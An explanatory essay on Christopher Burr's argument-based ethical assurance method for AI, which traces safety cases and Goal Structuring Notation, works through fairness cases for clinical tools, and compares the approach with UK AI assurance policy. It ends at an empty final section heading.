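# Christopher Burr's case for argument-based assurance in AI governance

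## How safety cases became a method for ethical claims about AI

Argument-based assurance gives people justified confidence in a claim about a system through a structured argument, with evidence they can check. Engineers have used it for decades to argue that aircraft, reactors and railways are safe. Christopher Burr wants AI developers to do the same for ethical claims, such as that a system treats people fairly or that its users can get an explanation of its output.

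Burr works on data ethics and on digital twins, which are virtual models of physical systems that take in data from those systems. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026), which he co-wrote, lists him as Senior Researcher in Trustworthy Systems at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Most of his work on argument-based assurance is joint. He and David Leslie, a colleague at the Turing, set out the case for it in a preprint of October 2021, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published *Ethical assurance* in its 2023 volume. His later co-authors include Ibrahim Habli, Zoe Porter and Marten Kaas at the University of York, where much of the older engineering method also comes from.

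### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Disasters drove its development, and Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, car, aviation, medical, oil and gas, and defence industries now use safety cases too.

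In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) described a marked shift in what European regulators expected. Developers and operators had once mostly complied with prescriptive codes, but now had to present their own argument that a system was safe enough. This approach is attractive for AI because there is often no settled code to comply with. Keane and colleagues give incomplete and fast-changing guidance as one of their reasons for building an assurance case.

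For a long time safety cases were almost entirely prose, and often hard to follow. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the University of York's account of its own research and the uptake by industry, the York group first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of everyday arguments directly to industrial cases. This was not enough, because engineers needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, from a claim about the whole machine down to a single test. So in the early 1990s the group combined Toulmin's ideas with the goal hierarchies that software engineers were starting to use for requirements, to create Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

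A GSN diagram looks like a family tree. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. Rectangles hold goals, which are the claims. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how smaller claims support a larger one, and a circle holds a "solution", which refers to a piece of evidence. The remaining elements are contexts, assumptions and justifications. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context. The standard forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

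According to York's account, Adelard, a firm that sells software for writing safety cases, estimated that 75% of UK military aircraft had one in GSN by about 2013. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for the RAF's strike aircraft, includes an annex explaining the GSN symbols.

Kelly's doctoral thesis of 1998 turned the notation into a method with six steps. Hawkins illustrates them with a pump that delivers insulin to patients:

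1. State the claim: the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. Define its terms. A design document fixes which pump, a user's guide fixes "routine use", and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
3. Choose a strategy, here to argue hazard by hazard.
4. Define the basis of the strategy: the hazards are the ones in the project's hazard log.
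5. Carry the strategy out by writing a claim for each hazard (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), then return to step 1 for each of them.
6. Once a claim is specific enough for evidence to support it directly, cite the evidence.

None of this guarantees that an argument is sound. The Working Group says explicitly that using GSN does not establish that the claims drawn in it are true. An official review found that the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, an aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, was full of errors.

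### From safe to ethical

By 2021 several researchers were writing assurance cases for machine learning, but nearly always to argue that a system was safe. In the preprint of *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) discuss Ward and Habli's template for arguing that a model is interpretable enough for its intended context. They admire the template but object that it requires interpretability only because an opaque model might be dangerous. A patient may be owed an explanation for other reasons, such as informed consent, even if the opaque model is perfectly safe.

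They start by defining argument-based assurance as a process of using "structured argumentation" to assure another party that a claim about a property of a system "is warranted given the available evidence". Their definition of ethical assurance keeps this structure but changes the wording in two ways. The claims become "normative claims about the corresponding ethical properties of a system", and the assurance has to be "reviewable", so that outsiders can examine and dispute the argument.

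It also adds work before the argument begins, because a team has to identify which ethical values its project affects and decide what each means in that setting. Burr and Leslie treat principles as too general to settle what anyone should do, and so as starting points for deliberation. In their example, respecting autonomy requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps assess people with mental health disorders. They see this early reflection as the main departure from the engineering tradition.

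To show why safety is too narrow a goal, Burr and Leslie point to a power station that operates safely and reliably while its pollution harms the environment. A safety case for the station could be flawless and leave the pollution out. They concede in a footnote that a broader notion of safety could include pollution, and say that their point is about what engineers' concepts tend to cover in practice. But the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, already covers environmental arguments alongside safety arguments, and the Working Group calls GSN a generic language for arguments in any domain. Engineers could therefore always have used GSN to make an ethical claim. Burr and Leslie's contribution is mostly a procedure for choosing such a claim, giving it a definite meaning and working out what would count as evidence for it.

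### Reflect, act, justify

The procedure follows the life of a project, which Burr and Leslie divide into design, development and deployment. In design, the team plans the project, formulates the problem, and obtains and initially explores the data. In development, it prepares the data, then selects, trains, tests and documents a model. In deployment, it builds the model into a working system, trains the users, monitors performance, and eventually updates or retires the model. Burr and Leslie draw these stages as a spiral because retiring one model usually means planning the next. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, keep the scheme but arrange it into three phases of four stages each.

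The early stages of a project matter most to the ethical argument. Burr and Leslie complain that frameworks billed as "end-to-end" often leave little room for questions that arise before data collection, even though a team may make its most consequential choices then. In one of their examples, from children's social care, a model that predicts which children are "at risk" needs a measurable proxy for risk, such as whether a child enters care within six months of a visit from child protective services. Choosing that proxy is an ethical decision as much as a statistical one, and later testing can't settle whether the choice was reasonable.

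At each stage, the team reflects, acts and justifies. When it reflects, it sets the goal and works out which properties of the system or the project would secure that goal. It then acts to bring those properties about, and justifies its claims by gathering evidence of what it did and linking that evidence to them. The team repeats this cycle because a decision during development can undermine what it assumed at the start.

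Kelly had already asked for something similar in safety engineering, with a preliminary outline of the argument, an interim version as the design became more settled, and an operational version that included test results. Burr and Leslie turn this sequence into a cycle by linking the last version back to the first. Models lose accuracy as the world changes and their training data no longer matches it, and social expectations change too, so an argument that convinced people at launch may not convince them three years later.

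### A hospital triage tool

Burr and Leslie apply the method to a hypothetical hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by their expected risk of clinical deterioration and offers guidance to the healthcare professional in charge. The algorithm learns from labelled examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where *x* is a patient's symptoms and measurements and *y* is the outcome, and then predicts *y* for new patients.

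Before building anything, the team considers what could go wrong ethically. The tool might classify some groups of patients less accurately than others and so widen existing health gaps. It might also sway the professional's judgement in ways that neither the professional nor the patient can question, which threatens informed consent. The team therefore has to address both fairness and explainability, and decide how they relate. It could place either one under the other, treat them as parallel goals with shared supporting claims, or build a separate assurance case for each. For simplicity, Burr and Leslie place explainability under fairness.

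The obvious goal claim is "This decision support tool is fair." They reject it because it doesn't specify which notion of fairness the team has in mind. A first revision, that use of the tool helps advance health equity, is better but still leaves out who uses it and where. The final version is that the tool, when used by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting, can help advance health equity. Linked boxes define the tool, the setting and "health equity" more fully. These definitions matter a good deal because "can help advance" is a modest phrase, and without a demanding definition of health equity, a tool that did very little could satisfy the claim.

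The team next sets out the property claims, which are more specific and together support the goal claim. The team might worry about diagnostic access bias. People who live far from a clinic, or cannot afford to attend one, get fewer tests, so their illnesses are missing from the data and a model trained on that data may misjudge them. The team might therefore ask clinical experts and social care workers who know the site where the data originated to review the dataset. The property claim would then be, roughly, that an independent panel of experts assessed the dataset to ensure that the team had minimised the effect of bias before developing the model.

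Burr and Leslie say that this claim may be necessary but is not enough on its own to support the goal claim. Other claims are needed too, for instance about which biases the panel looked for. Some of these will concern how the team ran the project, and others will concern the software itself. The claim also needs evidence, which can be any document that the project produces. One document can support several claims, as an equality impact assessment from the planning stage might.

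The panel claim contains two claims that need different evidence. Kaas and colleagues accept meeting records as evidence that a suitably diverse team took part in a design, and minutes would likewise show that the experts met and reviewed the data. To show that the bias had shrunk, the team would also need figures, such as a comparison between the patients in the dataset and the population that the hospital serves.

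Even good evidence can fail to support a claim if no reason links the two. Toulmin called such a reason a "warrant". In Burr and Leslie's illustration, someone hears a knocking sound and concludes that a friend is very likely at the door. The sound justifies that conclusion only because the friend is due at about this time. People usually leave warrants unspoken, but anyone writing an assurance case has to state them.

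Suppose the team behind the triage tool adjusts its classifier so that the output has no correlation with a protected attribute such as age. The team then claims that the tool is fair, citing test results that show the adjustment worked. Suppose also that 20 in every 100 older patients will deteriorate, compared with 5 in every 100 younger ones, and that the adjusted tool flags 10 in every 100 from each group as high risk. The correlation with age is zero, so the team's evidence is accurate. But the claim of fairness looks very doubtful, because the tool misses at least half of the older patients who will deteriorate.

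So the team should give readers a reason to think that this constraint is the right one here. In Burr and Leslie's account, the warrant is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint, through deliberative dialogue, as the most appropriate way to build the project's notion of fairness into the system. This makes the choice procedurally legitimate but does not guarantee that it is a good one, though a panel that included older patients and geriatricians would have had a fair chance of spotting the problem above. The warrant is also defeasible, meaning that new evidence or a better objection could overturn it. For example, evidence that the group was unrepresentative would break the link between the test results and the claim.

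### A simpler notation and a new name

Burr and Leslie build an assurance case from five elements: the goal claim, property claims, warrants, evidential claims (short statements of what the evidence is) and the evidence itself. They say that they preferred "representational simplicity" to completeness, and that their diagrams can express much less than GSN. They kept the notation simple so that patients and social care workers could help shape the argument without training in safety engineering.

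Using a simpler notation than GSN has real drawbacks. GSN's strategy element lets an author explain why a group of smaller claims is enough to establish a larger one, which a reader of the triage case would want to know about its property claims. GSN also specifies that an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. Extensions to the notation let engineers turn an argument into a reusable pattern, split a large case into modules, or attach a separate argument about how far to trust a piece of evidence.

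Another extension adds objections to the diagram. Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which gives a reason to think a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which attacks the support for the claim but leaves its truth open. Figures showing that older patients were missed would rebut the triage team's claim of fairness, and proof that the stakeholder group was unrepresentative would undercut it. Burr and Leslie want outsiders to raise such objections, but none of their five elements provides a place to record them.

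By February 2024, ethical assurance had become Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a name that covers both the method and an open-source platform for building assurance cases. Since then, according to the University of Glasgow's *Christopher Burr* (2025), Burr has led a publicly funded project on the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins with York and a unit of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

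The notation was reduced after the name changed, then expanded. Kaas and colleagues describe three basic elements, which are a top-level claim, intermediate claims and evidence. They ask authors to spell out the link between evidence and claim where a lay reader would otherwise miss it. Keane and colleagues list seven elements by January 2026: goal claim, property claim and evidence, plus the context, strategy, assumption and justification of GSN. They explain that the platform now follows GSN but spares its users the detailed rules. The list has no separate warrant and still no element for a challenge. A justification records the team's reasoning, such as why it chose a particular metric, so the triage team's reasons for its fairness constraint would now go there.

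## Why Burr thinks structured arguments support trust, accountability and regulation

Burr argues that a project team must decide what a principle such as fairness requires of its particular project, then show others that it met the requirement. The usual tools, such as model documentation and audits, produce evidence without explaining why it supports the team's claim. A structured argument adds that explanation and lets outsiders check it. Burr and his co-authors expect this checking to build trust, make developers answerable for their choices and give regulators material they can use, though some steps in this reasoning are much stronger than others.

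### Principles need specifying

Burr and Leslie point out that transparency can't mean full disclosure in criminal justice or healthcare, where some information is too sensitive to release. They also treat principles as *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed by other reasons. In *More than a checklist exercise* (2024), Sophie Arana, a colleague of Burr's at the Turing, lists five steps for a team applying such principles: identify the relevant ones, weight them against the project's goals, specify them, revise them with stakeholders, and implement them through particular actions.

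The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows what can happen when developers don't publicly justify their choice of fairness measure. As Kaas and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS discriminatory in 2016 because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Critics of that analysis replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings can be true because the two sides used different measures of fairness. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) note in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* that developers often cannot satisfy several such measures at once. More testing would not have settled which measure to use, so someone had to argue for one over the other. The company that developed COMPAS has kept its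 reasoning from the public.

Developers owe people reasons for how they specify a principle. Those reasons may not need to take the form of an assurance case, since a clear memo might be enough.

### What documents and audits leave out

Developers already have many ways to document their work. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a trained model, including its intended use and performance. An audit examines a system or an organisation against some standard. Burr and Leslie think these tools have value but are "nowhere near enough". They mainly object that the tools form a "disorganised toolbox". Each one produces evidence, but a developer who has used them all still hasn't explained how that evidence bears on a claim such as "this system is fair".

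Burr and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right about 98 of 100 patients. Its developer cites this figure to show that the tool is safe to deploy. But the two patients it gets wrong are the only two from a second group, so the figure, though accurate, doesn't support the developer's claim. A model card that broke accuracy down by group would also reveal the problem, but someone would still have to argue that these were the right groups to compare.

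Checklists have a similar weakness. Arana points out that a team needs a reason to choose one checklist over another, and that completing the wrong one can create a false sense of security.

Burr and Leslie also complain that audits and similar checks arrive "a moment too late", after the team has made the decisions that matter. This is less convincing, because a team can write a datasheet while it collects the data, and one of the proposals they criticise, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, was for an internal audit that runs throughout development. An assurance case can also come late. Burr and Leslie concede that a team may not be able to write its full argument until the claims and evidence are in place, and that this could encourage rationalisation after the fact. The remedy is to start early with any of these tools.

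### What a written argument lets others check

Suppose an organisation wants to buy a therapy chatbot for service members returning from deployment. The example comes from the Alan Turing Institute's *Presenting Trustworthy Assurance*, part of a project on digital mental healthcare that Burr and his co-author Powell reported on in 2022. The developer claims that the chatbot is an accessible alternative to human-led therapy, and cites the ratings that service members gave its avatar. The buyer can accept that the ratings are genuine but object that they show only that people found the avatar friendly and realistic. If the developer had provided only the ratings, the buyer would have had to guess what claim they were meant to support.

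Writing the argument down can also help the people who make it. Burr and colleagues describe a partial fairness case for a research tool that measures scar tissue in the heart from scans. The team wrote six claims and realised it had no evidence for the claim that the tool's images help patients take part in decisions. It then identified ways to gather some, including surveys and focus groups. The team had taken care over the balance of sexes in its data (42% of patients were female), but recognised it still had to check accuracy for other groups, such as elderly patients. This is one small trial of the method by people who advocate it, though the gaps they found were in their own work.

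### A tool for people with type 2 diabetes

Kaas and colleagues, including Burr, worked through a more detailed example. Researchers at York had built a tool to help clinicians predict which people with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of developing hypertension, for instance within six months. They selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records from the Bradford area for training and testing. They kept the 20 variables that appeared most often, such as body mass index and blood cell counts, and filled in missing values with the average from other patients.

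The researchers then trained four common types of model and combined their predictions. They judged the results by accuracy, which is the share of cases the tool classifies correctly, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. These were the default metrics of a standard software package.

Kaas and colleagues think a fairness case has to justify the use of popular models and default metrics, even though neither seems unfair on the face of it. It also has to justify how the team filled in missing values. The fact that other researchers made the same choices is no reason to think those choices are fair to patients.

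Filling in missing values with averages is a technical decision with ethical consequences. Suppose patients who rarely see a doctor tend to be heavier than average and are more likely to have no body mass index on record. Using the average would make them look lighter than they are, and the model might underestimate their risk. The default metrics could easily hide this because they pool all patients. The cut to 42,000 records, for which Kaas and colleagues give no reason, raises a similar worry about whom the sample leaves out.

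Kaas and colleagues report no statistical fairness test on the tool, and mention passing one only as an example of evidence that a fairness case might cite. They argue that a pass would not be enough to show that the tool is fair, partly because developers can game some measures. If a hiring model favours men, its developer can add a rule that selects one woman for every man, and the model stays as biased as before. A pass also does not settle whether the team chose the right measure, which was the problem with COMPAS.

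Such tests also usually consider only the people who receive the predictions. Even if the diabetes tool treats patients equally, it may be unfair to clinicians who have to monitor it on top of their other duties or take the blame when it goes wrong.

The exercise helped identify decisions that a purely technical account would leave out. There is no sign that it improved the tool, since the researchers had already made these decisions. Burr and colleagues say in their 2024 report that full assurance cases were "not yet possible" for either the diabetes tool or the heart tool, because research on both was continuing. For the diabetes tool, they map out fairness questions for each stage of the project, but most are still unanswered.

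### Trust through active enquiry

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002, that a society in which people can place trust needs ways to "actively check one another's claims". Burr and Leslie call their adaptation of this idea active enquiry. The developer presents its assurance case as the start of a conversation. The people affected can question both the evidence and the goal, and the developer revises the case in response. They think this is better than transparency alone, because a company can disclose so many documents that nobody can find the ones that matter.

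O'Neill also acknowledged that active checking is hard for many people. Burr and Leslie agree and add that intellectual property rights and a lack of technical knowledge often hinder it. They suggest presenting a case in layers, with a plain-language version for the public and more sensitive material for those with permission to see it. They also worry that software that writes documentation automatically could produce far too much of it while developers lose touch with their own projects.

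Even with a plain-language layer, most patients will probably never read an assurance case and will have to rely on a patients' group, a journalist or a regulator to read it for them. The case can still help those readers decide whether a system deserves trust, but Burr and Leslie leave open the empirical question of whether this kind of openness leads the public to trust it.

### Accountability and the courtroom tests

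The Alan Turing Institute's chatbot example also shows how an assurance case could make developers accountable. In it, the buyer asks why the developers chose a female avatar and how they measured the chatbot's clinical efficacy for different groups. The Institute describes the claims in an assurance case as "publicly contestable reasons" for such decisions. If the developers record their reasons at the time, they will find it harder to invent better ones after something goes wrong.

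Reasons need evidence, and Burr and Leslie borrow three tests for it from the law:

- **Relevance:** the evidence has to bear on the claim. Ratings of an avatar's friendliness have little bearing on whether therapy is accessible.
- **Materiality:** the evidence has to matter to the outcome. If both parties to a lawsuit accept that one of them broke a contract, further proof of the breach is relevant but not material.
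- **Admissibility:** the rules have to allow the evidence. Courts may exclude hearsay even when it is both relevant and material.

A reviewer then judges whether the evidence is sufficient, both for each specific claim and for the goal claim.

The analogy with a court is useful for relevance and materiality but not for admissibility, because courts have judges who apply rules about what to exclude, and Burr and Leslie propose no such rules for assurance cases. They say there is no general answer about what evidence should count, and that it depends partly on whether the recipient accepts the evidence as a reason.

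A court also hears from an opponent, but Burr and colleagues quote a warning from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group that assurance cases typically argue only one side. They respond by appealing to "public reason", the idea that developers should give reasons that others could reasonably accept and, where they can, open the case to public criticism. But nobody has a duty to supply that criticism, and a developer may face no penalty for giving bad reasons. For projects that several organisations share, Burr and Leslie do suggest contracts that make each party legally accountable for its own claims.

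### Regulation and argument patterns

Burr and Leslie suggest that regulators could encourage or require activities, such as impact assessments, that generate important evidence for an assurance case. Regulators could do this without demanding a full assurance case.

Burr and Leslie have larger hopes for argument patterns, reusable templates for a given type of assurance case. Experts can design a pattern from first principles, as York researchers did with the PRAISE pattern in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). But Burr and Leslie think patterns will have more legitimacy if they grow out of practice. For example, if several cases about protecting human dignity in criminal justice came to share a structure, later teams could start from that structure. Patterns that spread through an industry this way could eventually become standards.

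Burr and Powell's project took a related route by holding workshops on digital mental health technology and building patterns around the themes that participants raised. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* presents two of them. The fairness pattern calls for four arguments:

- **Bias mitigation:** the team used open methods to find and reduce bias, so that stakeholders can judge whether it dealt with the biases that concern them.
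- **Non-exclusion:** the technology does not shut people out, for instance through poor accessibility or by leaving some of them with an inferior service.
- **Non-discrimination:** the technology does not discriminate, and the team has considered disadvantages outside equality law, such as poor housing. The team also has to explain its choice of any statistical measure.
- **Equitable impact:** the benefits are fairly shared and last over time, with particular weight on the people who most need support.

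The last of these matters because a product that harms nobody may also help hardly anybody.

The explainability pattern covers how the team ran the project as well as how the system reaches a particular result. It calls for arguments about transparency and accountability, responsible project governance, informed decision-making and sustainable impact. Under transparency, the team should declare its funding and conflicts of interest, as participants with lived experience of these technologies requested. Users should also be able to challenge an outcome as well as have it explained to them.

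The two patterns addressed the fair distribution of risks and benefits. An assessment form used for digital health products at the time did not cover this, though it covered clinical safety, data protection, security and interoperability.

However, the Alan Turing Institute does not prescribe evidence for either pattern, reasoning that the right evidence depends on the system, its users and its setting, and that many relevant standards do not exist yet. It also warns against treating the patterns as compliance checklists. This is sensible for a starting template, but a regulator needs a requirement that a product can fail. Until someone decides how much evidence is enough, even a careless developer could fill in the fairness pattern.

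### Would an outside audit do better?

An independent audit avoids the most obvious weakness of an assurance case, which is that the developer writes it. The developer chooses the claims and the evidence, and its money and reputation depend on the conclusion. Readers can challenge what the case includes, but they can't easily spot an embarrassing test result that the developer left out. An auditor with proper access can choose its own tests and examine what the developer would rather it didn't. Outsiders, not the developer, published the racial disparity in COMPAS's errors. Even in the Turing's own invented example, where a betting company predicts which users are problem gamblers, users trust the company's explanations more when they know that a professional auditor has validated them.

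Burr and Leslie think audits complement their method. They suggest that certification could serve as "trusted evidence" within a case, and that independent auditors could examine material too sensitive to publish. Burr and colleagues also list bias and compliance audits among the techniques organisations should use alongside TEA.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that audits make arguments unnecessary. ProPublica's analysis found a disparity, but people still needed an argument about measures of fairness to decide what it meant. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about independence. A developer that cites an audit may have picked the auditor and set the question, and it decides which claim the findings are used to support. For example, an auditor might confirm that a hospital's data is accurate, and the developer might then cite the report for a claim about health equity that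 the auditor never examined. To address this worry, the auditor would need to review the whole case, ask for the evidence that the developer omitted, and answer to someone other than the developer. Burr and Leslie's method allows such a review but does not require one.

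## How the approach fits UK policy on AI assurance

The UK government has tried to build a market for independent checkers. On 8 December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, published its plan, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. Burr and Leslie had posted their preprint two months earlier, so they were not replying to the roadmap. Both documents start from the worry that people can't tell which AI systems deserve their trust. But the CDEI uses "assurance" to mean a range of services that organisations can buy, while Burr uses it to mean a method of argument.

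### The CDEI's market for trust

The CDEI separates trust from trustworthiness. People can be harmed by trusting a system that doesn't deserve it, or miss the benefits of a good system because they distrust it. The CDEI wants "justified trust", where people trust a system that deserves it, and it identifies two obstacles. The information problem is that organisations need a reliable way to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. The communication problem is that they then have to convey the evidence to others at the right level of detail. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool would face both, because someone has to test the tool properly and then explain the results to managers, clinicians and patients.

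The CDEI's remedy was a new industry of firms that independently verify whether AI systems do what their makers claim. In the short version of its roadmap, it hoped that the UK would have a thriving market of such firms within five years, and thought this market could be worth billions of pounds, as the UK's cyber security industry already was. In *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022) advise reading the roadmap as part of the government's wider industrial agenda. They had a stake in that agenda, since they worked at Holistic AI, one of the firms the CDEI gives as examples.

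UK policy models the AI assurance industry on accountancy. An assurance engagement in accountancy has three parties: the organisation responsible for the accounts, the practitioner who examines them and the user who relies on the result. The engagement also needs an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. Burr and Leslie ask for evidence and a conclusion too, but in their method the developer writes the argument and presents it directly to the people who will rely on it, with no practitioner in between.

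The CDEI sorts participants in the AI assurance market into four groups: the AI supply chain, firms that sell assurance, independent researchers and critics, and supporting bodies such as regulators and standards organisations. The supply chain includes developers, executives who buy systems, frontline users and the people whom a system affects. In the CDEI's table of roles, everyone in the supply chain helps demonstrate that a system is trustworthy except the affected people, whose entry is "N/A". Under the CDEI's scheme, they only need to understand enough to exercise their rights. Burr and Leslie would give them a say in what the system has to achieve.

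To build the market, the CDEI set six priorities:

| Priority | Problem in 2021 | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Organisations mostly sought assurance about risks to their reputation | They understand the full range of risks and ask for evidence about them |
| Market | Services were new, fragmented and focused on developers' needs | A competitive market offers a full range of services |
| Standards | Many projects existed, but few produced the kinds of standard that assurance needs | Standards bodies agree on how to measure risks and manage AI |
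| Professionalisation | Nobody knew which model would suit the field | Professional and accreditation bodies work out a route together |
| Regulation | Only some regulators had turned their concerns into things an assessor could check | Regulators do this across all the sectors they oversee |
| Independent research | Researchers had weak links with industry | Companies make room for researchers to find risks and develop techniques |

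In an April 2021 blog post, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards*, the CDEI had also complained that people used "audit" loosely for two activities, and its distinction between them helps to place Burr's method. Compliance assurance, such as certification, compares a system with existing standards and depends on independent third parties. Risk assurance, such as an impact assessment, is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. Outsiders may contribute expertise, but they don't have to be independent. The December roadmap drops both terms and instead arranges techniques along a spectrum, from impact assessment, for harms that are uncertain or hard to observe, to formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a requirement.

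Assurance cases are missing from the roadmap's table of techniques. By the April post's definitions, writing one is mostly risk assurance, because the team has to judge which harms matter and how much evidence is enough. The CDEI's ideal was for a developer to look for bias internally and then have an external body test that work. It would be sensible for the developer to give that body an assurance case.

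### Where the two approaches meet

Kaas and colleagues, including Burr, distinguish assurance, the activity of establishing justified confidence in a claim, from an assurance case, which is one of several methods for doing so. They count the CDEI's work as a sign of growing interest in assuring ethical claims, but note that the CDEI uses "assurance" to mean building trust or confidence and "not necessarily" building an assurance case.

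Argument-based assurance is compatible with UK policy, since an assurance case can organise the evidence that the AI assurance market produces. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the UK government's guidance for organisations new to the subject, describes an imaginary company that has trained a system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor finds that the system favours people from a certain area, which could disadvantage some groups by ethnicity, age or disability, and helps the developers correct it. The audit doesn't establish whether the company now recruits fairly. An assurance case could cite a repeat audit as evidence that the correction worked, then add claims about matters the auditor never examined, such as whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

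The CDEI's reasoning is compatible with argument-based assurance. The CDEI points out that a performance test can show that a system meets its requirements but can't show that they were the right requirements. It adds that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from errors in coding or testing. The CDEI would use risk and impact assessments to catch such flaws. Burr and Leslie would also make the team defend its requirements in writing, so that anyone who disagrees can see the reasons.

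### Where they pull apart

A market in certificates needs fixed standards, so that an assessor who has never met the developer can test a product against them. ForHumanity, a non-profit that the CDEI cites as an example, wants audit rules to be binary, so that a system either complies or doesn't. The CDEI thought that "auditing" AI without agreed standards was closer to giving advice, and by 2024 the government's guidance stated that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". By that definition, even a well-argued fairness case would be advice if its goal came from discussions with patients rather than from an agreed standard.

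A practical reason for this strictness is that two certificates against the same standard would be much easier to compare than two separate assurance cases. Suppose two companies sell triage tools to hospitals, and each has consulted patients and settled on a different meaning of fairness. Both might have excellent assurance cases, but a hospital would struggle to use them to choose between the tools.

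Still, the CDEI considers a universal standard for fairness very unlikely, and warns that certifying a system without an agreed standard could create false confidence. It would rather standardise how bias is measured and have the acceptable level depend on context. Where an assessment is subjective, it says, what ultimately matters is that the person relying on the assurance at least agrees with the criteria. This is very close to Burr and Leslie's view that the quality of evidence depends partly on whether the recipient accepts it as a reason.

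Someone has to decide how much bias is acceptable in a particular hospital, and an assurance case is a good place to record and defend that decision. Burr and Leslie's remaining disagreement with the CDEI is mostly about who should do the assuring. The CDEI thinks a developer's assurance of its own product will often be insufficient without independent verification, because of the developer's business interests. Burr and Leslie leave that verification optional.

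### Official support without a requirement

The first official support for ethical assurance cases came before Burr and Leslie's preprint. In 2020 the Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. Annexe 5 of the guidance covers argument-based assurance cases and contrasts them with an older approach that applied "one-size-fits-all general standards" and often treated governance as a box-ticking exercise after the fact.

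The annexe already extends assurance cases beyond safety, to goals such as fairness and responsibility. One of its sample claims is that the outcome a model predicts, or the measurable proxy for that outcome, does not reflect structural bias. The same issue arises when choosing a proxy for risk in children's social care. Burr and Leslie therefore didn't introduce the idea of a fairness case to UK regulators, but they developed it in much more detail.

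The ICO and the Turing also suggest using assurance cases in procurement. A vendor could offer a set of cases in advance, and the buyer could check them against its own criteria and pass the explanation on to the people affected. They expect the cases to help third-party auditors too, by collecting the arguments and evidence in one place. They list an international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC 15026-2, which can guide the form of an argument even where its content can't be standardised.

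The annexe recommends assurance cases as a "reasonable way" to document a project but does not require anyone to write one. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act and may change it. The guidance's reading list includes the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005, which legally require offshore oil and gas operators to prepare a safety case, but no comparable duty applies to ethical claims about AI.

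TEA also appears in the government's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, an online catalogue that the CDEI launched in June 2023. Scott, in *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, invited organisations to submit their own case studies, and the law firm Burges Salmon, in *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, noted that the government does not endorse them. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's entry, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, presents TEA as a way to put the government's five regulatory principles into practice: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. It adds that a case can bring together evidence from sources such as model cards and international standards, but acknowledges that writing one may take significant time.

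The government's 2024 guidance also mentions the work, but as research. It names the Turing as an example of a research body and describes its collaboration with York on trustworthy and ethical assurance. Its list of techniques that organisations should consider ranges from risk assessment to formal verification but, like the CDEI's list, leaves out assurance cases.

The platform now has three parts, which the Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes as a tool for drawing cases, a curriculum and a community. Users can publish their cases and argument patterns, and comment on individual elements to question evidence or flag a concern. Objections recorded this way do not become part of the argument, and the owner of a case controls who may comment.

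Research funders, alongside the Turing, have paid for most of this work. Burr received grants from a UK research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems (July 2021 to June 2022), from a partnership between York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation (April to December 2023), and from a publicly funded programme on responsible AI (March to September 2024). Since October 2024, funding has come through a programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation, led by Steven Niederer. These grants show that funders thought the method worth developing, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on it would need to know whether it works.

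The approach's closest link to policymakers is Burr's digital twins project. Its government partner was the unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that succeeded the CDEI. Officials saw the method directly through the project, but the department has not since written it into policy.

### Policy in 2025 and 2026

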